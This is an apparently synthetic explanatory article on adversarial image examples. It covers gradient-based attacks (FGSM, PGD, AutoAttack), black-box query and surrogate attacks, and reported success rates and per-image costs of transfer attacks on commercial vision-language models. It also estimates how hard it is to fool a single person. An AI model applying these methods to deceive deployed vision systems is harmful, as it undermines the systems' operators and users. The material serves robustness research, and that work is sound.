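# Adversarial examples for people and for machines: what they cost to compute, and why human perception is harder to steer

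## What is an adversarial example, and what would one for a person be?

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately altered, but only slightly, so that the person or machine classifying it gives a different answer. The input is usually a photograph, and the classifier is usually a neural network that converts pixel values into a probability for each label on a fixed list. Computer scientists have studied such images since the early 2010s, at first as a puzzle about neural networks and soon as a security problem. The question of whether they can also fool people is newer and harder to state, because most of the field's vocabulary is designed for cases where a machine classifies the input and a human judges whether it was wrong.

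### The panda and the gibbon

The textbook case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, classified correctly. The gradient of the network's error with respect to the image gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change increases the error. They changed every value by 0.007 in that direction, and GoogLeNet's label became "gibbon", though a person still sees a panda. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that the change is smaller than one step of an ordinary 8-bit image file, so saving the picture in that format would erase it.

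A change this small can have a large effect because the effects of changing each pixel value add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results. Random changes mostly cancel in the sum, but changes that match the signs of their weights all increase it. In an image of 150,528 values, with weights of similar size, matched changes move the sum about 388 times as far as typical random changes of equal size. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks behave enough like this sum for the same method to work on them.

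Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), a year before the panda example. They made hard-to-see changes to a set of photographs that caused AlexNet, an early image network, to label every one "ostrich". They found such a change for every network and every image they tried. Researchers have worked on defences ever since, but according to *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026), the problem is still far from solved.

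### The vocabulary of an attack

The attacker adds a *perturbation* δ, one number for each pixel value, to the starting image x and obtains x′ = x + δ. A *perturbation budget* ε caps the size of δ. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that produced a chosen label. Most later researchers fix ε and look for the most damaging perturbation within it.

An *untargeted* attack aims for any answer other than the original one, in practice by raising the network's error on the correct label. A *targeted* attack aims for one chosen answer by lowering the error on that label. The difference is large on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, because many of its 1,000 labels are closely related. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) observe in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that an untargeted attack may merely turn one breed of sled dog into another.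 The distinction also matters when the subjects are people. Any smudge over the animal's face will make them err more often, so a rise in errors is weak evidence that the attacker controls their answers, while a rise in one particular wrong answer is much better evidence.

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker reads the system's parameters and computes gradients through it, as with the panda. In a *black-box* attack, they can only submit inputs and look at outputs, and each input with its answer is a *query*. If earlier answers determine which image comes next, the procedure is a *closed loop*. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks separately by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and Vassilev, presenting the agency's taxonomy, lists query access among the capabilities. Separating knowledge from capabilities makes sense for human targets, because an attacker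 may know a great deal about vision in general and still have no gradient, while testing a willing volunteer provides only queries.

A black-box attacker can also use a *surrogate*, a model they control, in place of the target. They compute the image on the surrogate with a white-box attack and then show it to the target. If the image also fools the target, it *transfers*. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer between networks with different numbers of layers, and even between networks trained on different images.

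Nobody has a gradient for a brain, so an attack on a person has to rely on queries, transfer, or both. An image computed on a network has an unfair advantage on that same network, so *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compares people's answers with those of a second copy of the surrogate, trained from a different random start. Some of the paper's surrogates are *adversarially trained*, or *robust*, models, which are classifiers trained on attacked images so that small perturbations change their outputs less.

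### How large is a small change?

Researchers mostly measure the size of a change in two ways. The per-pixel measure, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single value. The whole-image measure, ℓ2, is the straight-line distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. The calculations below use values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Many papers instead give ε on the 0–255 scale of image files, so "ε = 16" and "16/255" are the same limit.

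The largest ℓ2 change possible within the per-pixel limit ε is ε × √150,528, or about 388 times ε, which happens when every value moves by the full limit.

| Per-pixel limit (ℓ∞) | Largest possible ℓ2 change, 224 × 224 colour image | Share of the typical distance between two photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 3.0 | 2% |
| 4/255 | 6.1 | 5% |
| 8/255 | 12.2 | 9% |
| 16/255 | 24.3 | 19% |
| 32/255 | 48.7 | 37% |

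The reference distance in the last column comes from Gaziv and colleagues, who found that two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. They estimate that random changes of up to 30 don't change people's answers, and they treat budgets up to 30 as small.

A limit on how much each value can change also limits the ℓ2 change, but an ℓ2 limit does not keep the change to each value small. An ℓ2 change of 30, spread evenly, comes to about 20/255 per value, but an attacker could instead use it to turn 300 pixels, a square of roughly 17 by 17, from black to white. ℓ2 figures also can't be compared directly across image sizes, because the same per-value limit allows a larger ℓ2 change in a larger image. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used pictures of 384 by 384 pixels in one experiment, and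 at that size a limit of 16/255 per value allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 42.

Neither number measures what a person notices. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a goldfinch in which an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, next to the same photograph with invisible random noise of the same size. The per-pixel limit rules out the pineapple, since pasting in a fruit changes some values enormously, but a change within that limit can still be obvious. The paper cites a case in which a pattern within 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain.

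Kurakin and colleagues stopped at ε = 16 on the grounds that people perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if at all. A newer test only partly supports this. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants sorted altered and untouched photographs, knowing that some had been altered. They flagged 42 percent of the altered ones at ε = 16 and 27 percent at ε = 8. They also misjudged some untouched photographs, so some of their correct flags were probably guesses.

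### Reading an answer from a person

Given the same image, a classifier with fixed parameters always returns the same probabilities for its labels, whereas a person gives one answer and may give a different one the next day. Experimenters therefore use *forced choice*, in which the observer must pick one of the listed answers on every trial. Elsayed and colleagues offered two options, such as cat or dog, while Gaziv and colleagues offered nine. With two options there is only one wrong answer, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, and an observer who thinks the picture looks like a fox must still choose cat or dog.

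Viewing time matters too. Elsayed and colleagues showed each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a mask, a series of high-contrast noise patterns meant to cut short further processing. At that speed people make mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so the error rate can reveal a small effect that perfect scores would hide. Gaziv and colleagues allowed 200 milliseconds and used no mask. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, set no time limit.

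Observers also sometimes answer at random, whatever the image, because they blink, stop paying attention or press the wrong key. The share of trials on which this happens is the *lapse rate* λ, which *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* assumes is below 5 percent. If an attentive observer would pick the attacker's target from a list of k options with probability p, the measured probability is (1 − λ)p + λ/k. Lapses therefore pull every result towards chance and make an attack look weaker than it was. Gaziv and colleagues estimated each observer's lapse rate by mixing in pictures of a blue circle or a blue triangle, which attentive observers almost never get wrong, and corrected the main results accordingly.

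A single answer gives little information about p. Even with a hundred independent answers, the standard error is 5 percentage points when p is near one half. Answers from one person shown the same picture a hundred times are not independent, because the person remembers it, so most laboratories average over people. Reznik and colleagues had 10 of their 60 participants judge each of 1,008 images, which they had designed to make classifiers disagree. On these images, the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85 to 87 percent of the time, which is a reasonable ceiling for the accuracy of any model of human judgment.

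A perturbation that shifts a group average like this one by ten points may have affected everyone a little or one person in ten completely, since both would produce the same average.

### What would count as a mistake by a person?

A classifier errs when its label differs from the correct one, and in image recognition the correct label is the one people give. Tramèr and colleagues express this with an *oracle* O, an ideal labeller, with a panel of people standing in for it. In the broadest definition, x′ is an adversarial example for a classifier f when f(x′) ≠ O(x′). Under this definition, people cannot have adversarial examples, because their answers are taken as correct.

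Elsayed and colleagues addressed this by correcting two common misunderstandings. A mistake can be defined without reference to human judgment, since whether a number is prime does not depend on what a hurried person guesses. The alteration can also be visible, since a person who now sees a dog instead of a cat has perceived a change. Photographs have no objective answer of the kind arithmetic has, so Elsayed and colleagues used the label people had given the original image and assumed that the perturbation was too small to change what the picture truly shows.

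The pineapple shows how that assumption can fail. Elsayed and colleagues had some protection, because their observers saw each picture for a fraction of a second, and viewers with unlimited time generally still gave the original label. When the observers themselves have unlimited time, there is no slower human judgment to check theirs against, and the team concede that future work on such observers will need a better source of truth than human labelling.

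Another possible standard is the judgment of other people. Tramèr and colleagues, working with handwritten digits, accepted that an altered digit had changed its class when at least 70 percent of their human evaluators agreed on the same new label. By that test, an image that changes one observer's answer but not the panel's has caused a mistake, while an image that changes everyone's answer has become a picture of something else. The starting-image standard, which Gaziv and colleagues use, counts both as successes. It is practical because it needs no second panel, but when large changes are allowed, a "success" may be a correct reading of an image that now shows something else.

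The reverse failure also occurs. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) built images that look like coloured noise to people but that a classifier still labels correctly with nearly full confidence.

### What an attack costs, and what a failed attack proves

An attacker needs computation, access and measurements, and can often use less of one by using more of another. Computation is machine time. Gaziv and colleagues needed at most five minutes on one graphics processor to make a hundred images, although training a robust surrogate had first taken about eight days on four. Access to the target ranges from its full parameters to only the label it outputs. Measurements are queries to the target. When the target is a person, each query is an experimental trial, which takes seconds and has to be paid for. Reznik and colleagues paid 12 dollars an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes,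 or some 240 dollars for 10,080 usable judgments, a little over two cents each.

Their method also shows how extra measurements can make up for less access to a classifier's internals. To make pictures on which two classifiers disagree, they used a search without gradients that tries 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds. One run could therefore take 11,000 queries to each classifier, most of which would have been unnecessary with a gradient. For a program, the extra queries only take more computing time.

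The claim that no small perturbation of an image would change a person's answer is stronger than the claim that no attacker could find one within their budget, though discussions of human resistance often merge the two. Even a long run of failed attempts does not show that no such perturbation exists. The theory in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) relies on the same distinction. A classifier could have adversarial examples and still be safe in practice if finding them took more computation than any attacker has, much as encryption is secure only against attackers with limited computing power.

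For people, testing alone cannot establish the claim about images, because there are too many images to test. Changing each color value in one 224 by 224 photograph by at most 2/255 can produce roughly 5 to the power of 150,528 other pictures, a number with more than 105,000 digits. For some classifiers, researchers can prove from the parameters that no change within a given size alters the label, and Tramèr and colleagues examine one such guarantee for handwritten digits. Nobody can write such a proof for a person, because nobody can read a person's parameters.

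A failed random search is especially weak evidence that no adversarial example exists. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, until people could hardly read them, and a neural network still classified 51 percent correctly. Tailored changes about sixteen times smaller reduced accuracy to zero. Random changes of up to 30 don't affect people, but this is almost no evidence about the effect of the worst change of that size.

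Elsayed and colleagues found that people with ample time to look generally resisted the images. These viewers may be fundamentally more robust, or they may be just as vulnerable to images that ordinary networks do not help find, and the study left both possibilities open. Gaziv and colleagues call their success rates lower bounds because their surrogates only approximate human vision. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, that makes errors under ordinary noise will have adversarial examples when its inputs have very many dimensions. Even if this is right and human adversarial examples must exist, the images that fool people need not be the ones that fool a network.

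## What does it cost to fool a fixed classifier?

When an attacker has a classifier's parameters, finding an adversarial example is an ordinary optimisation problem, and usually a short one. Without the parameters, the attack takes more computation, but the increase is often smaller than one would expect, because the attacker can do most of the optimisation on a surrogate model.

### Following the gradient

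The attacker first needs a measure of how wrong the network is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, L(x, y) = −log p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the probability the network assigns to the correct label y for the image x. The loss is about 0.1 when this probability is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

Next, the attacker computes the gradient ∇ₓL, which has one derivative for each of the photograph's 150,528 values. A forward pass runs the image through the network and computes the loss. A backward pass then applies the chain rule from the loss back to the pixels, which gives all the derivatives at once. Training a network uses the same two passes, but to change the weights instead of the image.

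The one-step method, which turned the panda into a gibbon, is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method computes an adversarial change to an image x with one forward and one backward pass through the classifier. If the classifier were a simple weighted sum, no other change of at most ε per pixel would increase the loss more. Real networks are more complicated, so the gradient measured at x may no longer be accurate once the image has moved by ε.

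*Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, takes smaller steps and measures the gradient again after each one:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y))).

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value and to the range 0 to 1. With ε = 8/255, about 0.031, and α a tenth of that, a pixel value that starts at 0.500 reaches 0.531 after ten upward steps, and an eleventh leaves it there. If the sign of the gradient then flips, the value decreases. In a targeted attack, the attacker puts the target label into L and subtracts the step. Under an ℓ2 limit, the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

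*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests classifiers with typical step counts, using the one-step method, 20 and 100 steps of PGD, and 30 steps of another gradient attack. The step size is ε/10, so 20 steps can move a pixel value across its whole allowed range. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, a 100-step attack takes roughly as much computation as classifying 300 photographs.

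An attack that fails after 100 steps may have got stuck, so many researchers report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes. Three use gradients: an untargeted and a targeted version of PGD, and a targeted attack called FAB. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's output scores, so it can find adversarial examples even when the gradients are uninformative.

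### Working from scores

A black-box attacker who can see the network's probabilities can still estimate a gradient. They pick a direction u, submit two slightly shifted copies of the image, and compute (L(x + hu) − L(x − hu)) / 2h, the slope of the loss along u. Doing this for every pixel value takes 301,056 queries per gradient, while the white-box attacker needs one forward and one backward pass. In practice, attackers use a rough estimate averaged over a modest number of random directions.

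An attacker can also use fewer queries by searching over fewer variables. The gradient-free search by Reznik and colleagues, which takes up to 11,000 queries per run, adjusts only the 130 numbers that control an image generator, which then produces the pixels. In *VisualJevBench*, Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities, scores or boxes instead of free text. They searched over settings such as the placement of a misleading caption or the angle of rotation, using Jev's numerical outputs to choose the next candidates. This changed up to 69.6 percent of initially correct answers. The alterations were plainly visible, so the result is little help in estimating how many queries a small perturbation would need.

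### Working from the final label

An attacker who sees only the final label can start with an image that already receives the wrong label, such as a photograph of the target object, and move it towards the original until the label is about to change back. For two photographs at the typical ℓ2 distance of 130, binary search takes 11 queries to locate the point where the label changes to within 0.1.

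Getting closer to the original is slower. The attacker submits small random variations of the borderline image, notes which ones keep the wrong label, and uses the results to estimate the direction of the boundary. They then move along it and halve the distance again. Each answer shows only whether the label is still wrong, which is at most one bit, whereas a probability can show a slight improvement long before the label flips.

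*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) describes a search that used similarly limited feedback, namely which of two images a vision-language model preferred. Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures. The researchers edited pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates, and kept the edits that won. One of their methods showed each pair to three judges in both orders and discarded any verdict that changed with the order, so each comparison took six calls. These edits were also large and natural-looking, such as a new background or different lighting.

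### Attacking through a surrogate

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) compared surrogate and query attacks on three commercial vision-language models: GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker saw only the models' written answers. Each of the 100 trials paired a starting photograph with a target photograph, and the attacker tried to make the model describe the first as if it were the second without changing any pixel value by more than 16/255.

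The VISTA attack uses eight openly available image encoders, which are networks that convert a picture into a list of numbers representing its content. It adjusts the starting photograph over 300 gradient steps until the encoders produce similar numbers for it and the target. This takes about 2,400 forward and backward passes, none of them through the commercial model.

VISTA also uses queries to decide which parts of the photograph to change most. It covers 40 regions with a grey patch, one at a time, and sends three questions about each version. With one more question about the untouched picture, this takes 121 queries. The regions that change the answers most when covered get more of the perturbation. VISTA-Victim sends these queries to the target, while VISTA-Proxy sends them to Qwen3-VL, an open model running on the attacker's machine. The table also includes two earlier surrogate attacks,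 M-Attack and FOA-Attack, and a version of AttackVLM that estimates gradients from the target's answers.

| Attack | Queries to the target, per image | Minutes per image | Success on GPT-5 | Success on Gemini 3.5 Flash | Success on Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, estimated gradients | about 800 | 20.0 | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| M-Attack | 0 | 1.1 | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 0 | 3.2 | 92% | 84% | 20% |
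| VISTA-Proxy | 0 | 6.4 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA-Victim | 121 | 9.1 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

AttackVLM's estimated gradients were close to useless. It used its 800 queries on eight steps, about 100 per gradient, which is very few for an image with so many pixel values. On GPT-5, a surrogate alone worked about as well as anything else, and the difference between 96 and 97 percent is not meaningful with 100 trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was harder to fool, but most of the improvement there came from querying an open model, without querying Claude. The success rate on Claude rose from 59 percent with 61 queries to 70 percent with 121, but only to 71 percent with 361. The 121 queries cost between 15 and 21 cents per image.

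These rates depend on a lenient definition of success. An automated judge compared the model's description of the altered photograph with its description of the target, and counted a similarity of at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 as a success. Human annotators agreed with 93.7 percent of the judge's verdicts on VISTA-Proxy. At a threshold of 0.7, VISTA-Victim's success rate fell to 45 percent on GPT-5, 40 percent on Gemini and 11 percent on Claude.

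The perturbation budget mattered more than the number of queries. At 8/255, VISTA-Victim succeeded on 82 percent of trials with GPT-5, 46 percent with Gemini and 5 percent with Claude. At 4/255, the figures were 26, 11 and 1 percent. The attack therefore succeeded more often at the larger budget, where people asked to sort altered photographs from untouched ones often spotted the alteration.

### Why a hard problem has cheap solutions

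Finding the smallest perturbation is much harder than finding a good one. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) studies networks built from sums, multiplications by constants and ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. It proves that deciding whether any image within ε of the original changes such a network's label is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed image is enough to check it, but no known method finds one whenever one exists in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

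The proof converts any formula over true-or-false variables into a ReLU classifier whose label changes exactly when the input encodes values that make the formula true. Anyone with a fast attack that never fails could then quickly determine whether a formula can be made true, even if it is a notoriously hard one.

Marro and Lombardi also measured how close simple attacks come to finding the nearest adversarial example. They trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. For roughly 2,250 images from each set, they compared the best result from seven simple attacks, including PGD and plain random noise, with the true nearest adversarial example from an exact solver. The simple attacks overestimated the distance by 2.0 to 4.7 percent on average. With fast settings, these attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer,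 whereas the whole study, including the exact solver, used about 45,000 processor-core hours.

The two results are compatible because the theorem covers every possible ReLU network, including ones built to encode a logic puzzle, which training on photographs isn't meant to produce. The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, each of which can be on or off. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the network is a weighted sum and the best change is easy to compute, so the hard part is choosing the pattern. When only small changes are allowed, many units probably cannot switch, and following the gradient gets close to the best change.

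An attacker also doesn't need to find the smallest perturbation exactly. A method that overshoots it by 4.7 percent still succeeds on every image that has an adversarial perturbation within the limit ε, except those whose smallest one is within roughly 4 percent of ε.

The measurement has two limitations. Marro and Lombardi left out about 12 percent of the MNIST images and 16 percent of the CIFAR-10 images because the solver failed to establish their true minimum, and these may include the cases where simple attacks do worst. The networks also had at most about 80,000 parameters. Swin-L, one of the classifiers in the next table, has nearly 2,500 times as many, which makes an exact check infeasible. Its measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it.

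In theory, defending a classifier is harder than attacking it. An attacker has to find one image that fools the classifier, while robust training has to find parameters for which every image within ε is safe. Marro and Lombardi proved that robust training, even for a single starting image, belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists generally expect to be strictly harder than NP. Like the first theorem, this one concerns the worst case.

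### What adversarial training buys

In practice, defenders settle for a partial solution: at each training step, they run a short attack on the training images and then adjust the weights to classify the attacked versions correctly. Reznik and colleagues used four existing ImageNet classifiers trained this way, with three steps of PGD and a limit of 4/255. The three attack steps make each update take about four times as much computation as in ordinary training. The accuracies below are for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The two classifiers that do best have nearly 200 million parameters each, and the other two have less than half as many. All four score 1.6 to 4.3 points higher against 100 steps of PGD alone than against AutoAttack, which finds some adversarial examples that PGD misses.

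| Classifier | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 | Accuracy on unaltered images | Share of correct answers that AutoAttack overturns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 79.7% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 78.8% | 24% |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 74.7% | 33% |
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 71.0% | 41% |

Models without such training lose almost all their performance under attack. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), LLaVA-v1.5, an open vision-language model with no adversarial training, averaged a score of 1.0 across four captioning and question-answering tests under a 4/255 attack, and scored zero on both question-answering tests.

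Newer leaderboard figures are similar. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed the 30 ImageNet classifiers that RobustBench, the field's main public leaderboard, lists for perturbations up to 4/255. Under AutoAttack, the best classifier kept 62.12 percent accuracy and the average was 46.69 percent. The leaderboard's most recent entry dates from 2024. Higher accuracy is possible, because training a much larger network on web-scale image data has beaten an earlier record by about 11 points.

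Bunzel found that robust classifiers score 8.5 points lower on ordinary photographs, on average, than normally trained networks of the same design. The top robust entry reaches 78.80 percent accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 91.0 percent for the best ordinary classifier.

The top entry offers little protection against an attacker who can choose the photograph. AutoAttack defeats it on about 21 percent of the images it otherwise gets right, so an attacker who tries five of those images will usually succeed on at least one.

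### What makes a fixed classifier cheap to attack

All of these methods rely on conveniences that come with a fixed program:

- The attacker can copy it. With a copy of the parameters, they can run every step of a white-box attack on their own machine, without contacting the original. When the parameters are secret, a surrogate may be good enough.
- They can reset it. A classifier with fixed parameters keeps no memory of earlier queries, so the thousandth version of a photograph meets the same classifier as the first.
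- They can run many copies in parallel. Reznik and colleagues made 2,688 separate searches for their main set of images, none of which had to wait for another.
- They can question it almost without limit. Those searches could have tested up to 29.6 million images, while the same study collected 10,080 judgments from people. Even a paid query to GPT-5 cost Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy about 0.13 cents, against more than two cents for one of those human judgments.
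- It gives the same answer each time. A tiny rise in the loss is then a real effect of the last change to the image, which is what makes it possible to estimate a gradient from scores.

An attacker lacks some of these conveniences with a commercial system, because its owner can charge for queries, limit them or replace the model. The system's answers to the same input may also vary a little, though Zeng and colleagues found that Jev's answers to unaltered inputs changed less than 2 percent of the time for most question types and less than 5 percent when it had to draw a box. To allow for this variation, they counted an attack as successful only after two wrong answers in at most three attempts. They also found that manipulations chosen on one set of images changed an average of 33 percent of correct answers on new images, so an attacker can reuse the results of a search.

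## What would it cost to find such an image by questioning one person?

An attacker who wants to fool one particular person, and has no model to use in their place, can only show that person pictures and record the answers. A person has none of the properties that make a fixed classifier easy to question.

To estimate the difference in cost, suppose each trial takes two seconds and the person earns 12 dollars an hour, the rate Reznik and colleagues paid. At 15 dollars, every cost rises by a quarter. Two seconds is fast. *Faces in the mist* (Rieth, Lee and colleagues, 2011) flashed pictures at students in trials of at most 0.8 seconds, but Reznik's participants, who worked at their own speed and also rated their confidence, needed about six seconds per trial. Real costs could therefore be three times the calculated ones.

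### Measuring a gradient with yes-or-no answers

The attacker can estimate the gradient one pixel value at a time, as with a classifier that returns only scores. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this takes 301,056 queries, which works out to about 167 hours of a person's time at two seconds per query. The result is a single gradient, and attacks on classifiers commonly use 20 to 100 of them.

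The 167-hour estimate also assumes that the person reports an exact probability every time, which people are bad at. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) notes that users struggle to estimate numerically how far a picture is from the one they have in mind, but can easily pick the closest of several. Experimenters therefore ask for choices, and a choice between two options gives at most one bit of information. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels with eight brightness levels can hold 30,000 bits, as the forum post *Reverse correlation* points out.

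To estimate a probability from a person's choices, the attacker has to repeat the question and count the answers. Suppose a person answers "dog" 50 percent of the time for one image and 51 percent for a slightly altered version. With n trials per image, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/n), because each answer has a variance of about 0.25. The one-point difference equals two standard errors when n = 20,000. The two images together need 40,000 trials, or about 22 hours at two seconds per trial, for one comparison. Even then, the measured difference would be less than two standard errors about half the time, because it varies randomly around the true value.

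The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference being measured. A ten-point difference needs 200 trials per image, or about 13 minutes for the pair, whereas half a point needs 80,000 per image. If the attacker made a one-point comparison for each of the 150,528 pixel values, the gradient would take 6 billion trials, or about 380 years of nonstop testing. The real number would be higher, because a slight change to a single pixel value would shift the answers by far less than a point.

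### Lapses, fatigue and memory

Lapses add little to the number of trials. An observer who answers at random on 5 percent of trials shrinks a one-point difference to 0.95 points, so the attacker needs about 11 percent more answers. Checking that the observer is paying attention adds more. In each session of 130 trials, Gaziv and colleagues used 10 for warming up, 10 for measuring the lapse rate and 10 for unaltered pictures, leaving 100 for the images they wanted to test. Reznik and colleagues spent 35 of their 203 main trials on attention checks and repeated pictures, and still dropped 4 of 64 participants for careless answers.

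Fatigue limits how long a session can be. Rieth and colleagues had students look for faces or letters in images of random dark blobs, and showed each student only 480 test images to limit boredom and tiredness. Across three experiments, they still excluded between 11 and 24.5 percent of the students, who had either missed too many easy targets in training or almost never reported seeing a target later. At 480 images per session, the 301,056 trials for one gradient would take about 627 sessions.

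Spreading those sittings over 627 people would save time, but it would produce a gradient averaged over the group. When two of Reznik's participants judged the same ambiguous picture, they agreed 81 percent of the time on average. The averaged gradient may therefore work on the group but be wrong for the one person the attacker is targeting.

The person also changes during the measurements, because they remember pictures, improve with practice and get used to the task. In *Individual differences in classification images of Mooney faces*, Canas-Bajo and Whitney (2022) generated fresh noise for every trial of a face-recognition experiment, so nobody saw the same picture twice. This avoids the memory problem, but the experimenter can't then repeat a trial exactly.

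A person may also notice what the questions are for. In *Reverse correlation*, a blogger judged 1,000 noisy faces as attractive or not in a little over an hour, and found it fairly easy to tell which features the answers were favouring. The blogger thought that anyone who wanted to avoid a particular result probably could. The calculations all assume a willing and honest volunteer.

Reznik and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each person's visual system may have its own adversarial weaknesses, which remain hidden because targeting one observer is so hard. The trial counts make this plausible, but they are not evidence that such weaknesses exist.

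### Changing every pixel at once

Psychologists use a method called *reverse correlation*, which is more efficient than testing one pixel value at a time because each trial gives a little evidence about every pixel. The observer sees pictures covered in random noise and sorts each into category A or B. The experimenter averages the noise from the A trials, does the same for the B trials, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is called a *classification image*. If darkness in one spot made the observer more likely to answer A, that spot comes out dark.

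In the theory behind the method, which Murray, Bennett and Sekuler set out in *Optimal methods for calculating classification images*, the observer compares each picture with an internal template, with some random error. *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014) describes the aim as finding a decision rule that makes the same mistakes as the observer.

For an attacker, such a template is a gradient. An observer who really multiplied each pixel value by a template weight and added up the results would be the simple weighted sum that explains the panda, and the most damaging small change would follow the template. Suppose that the noise in the picture and the observer's own random error influence the answers equally. After N trials on a picture with d pixel values, a change that follows the estimated template achieves roughly this share of the best possible effect for its ℓ2 size:

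√(0.32 / (0.32 + d/N))

When the number of trials equals the number of pixel values, the share is about one half. For the 224 by 224 photograph, that takes 150,528 trials, or 84 hours. By this calculation, reverse correlation gets a usable gradient from ordinary choices in half the time the one-pixel method needs with perfect graded answers.

But the noise has to be strong enough to sway the observer, and random changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 30 are probably too weak. If the noise in the picture affects the answers only a tenth as much as the observer's own error does, reaching the same accuracy takes about 50 times as many trials. Heavier noise makes the trials informative again, but the template then describes how the person reads a very noisy picture, which may differ from how they read a clear one.

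People also don't judge images by a weighted sum of pixels. The features of a natural image depend on clusters of neighbouring pixels that vary together, and white noise, in which each pixel varies independently, hardly ever produces such clusters. In *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework*, Schyns, Zhan and colleagues (2020) therefore judge it close to impossible to recover people's templates for realistic objects from white noise within the length of a human experiment.

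### What experimenters have recovered this way

With simple shapes, the method works even when the pictures contain nothing but noise. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns showed observers white noise. The observers firmly believed that they saw a letter S in one experiment and a smile on a face in another, and analyzing their answers produced images of what they had been looking for. Schyns and colleagues describe a similar face-detection experiment with noise pictures of only 32 by 43 pixels, which left 1,376 numbers to estimate.

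The number of trials can still be very large. In *Internal surface representations approximated by reverse correlation*, Gosselin, Bacon and Mamassian (2004) showed two observers 20,000 random-dot patterns and asked whether each contained a large raised plus sign, though none did. Such patterns appear in depth when each eye sees a slightly different version. At two seconds each, 20,000 trials take 11 hours. Rieth and colleagues considered their 480 answers per student too few for a reliable individual template, so they pooled the answers of everyone in an experiment. For faces, the pooled image showed only scattered dark patches until they added an oval outline to every picture. With the oval, more than 96,000 answers from 201 students produced a pattern of eyes, nose and mouth.

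*A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* reports that methods using noise alone typically needed thousands of trials per person, and that laying the noise over a blurred real picture cut this to several hundred, though the results stay blurry. *Reverse-correlating mental representations of sex-typed bodies* compared templates built from different numbers of trials. After 100 trials, the odds that viewers would call a body female were 3.5 times as high for the templates meant to be female as for the others. This ratio rose to 7.0 after 300 trials but only to 8.5 after 700. A few hundred answers can evidently capture a coarse property such as sex, but that is far less information than how each pixel affects what a person sees.

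Canas-Bajo and Whitney tried to measure individual people's templates. Six people completed 4,000 trials each over two days. On every trial they saw the same two-tone face twice, once with a noise pattern on top and once with the negative of that pattern, and chose the more face-like version. The noise had 4,092 adjustable numbers, but each day's template came from only 250 trials. For upright faces, one person's templates from the two days correlated at about 0.25, compared with 0.23 for templates from different people. Upside-down faces gave 0.18, no higher than the researchers got by shuffling the answers. Shuffled answers still give a correlation because all the templates for a face contain the same base picture. Even at two seconds a trial, each person spent more than two hours answering, and the personal part of the template was statistically detectable but very small.

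### Searching fewer numbers

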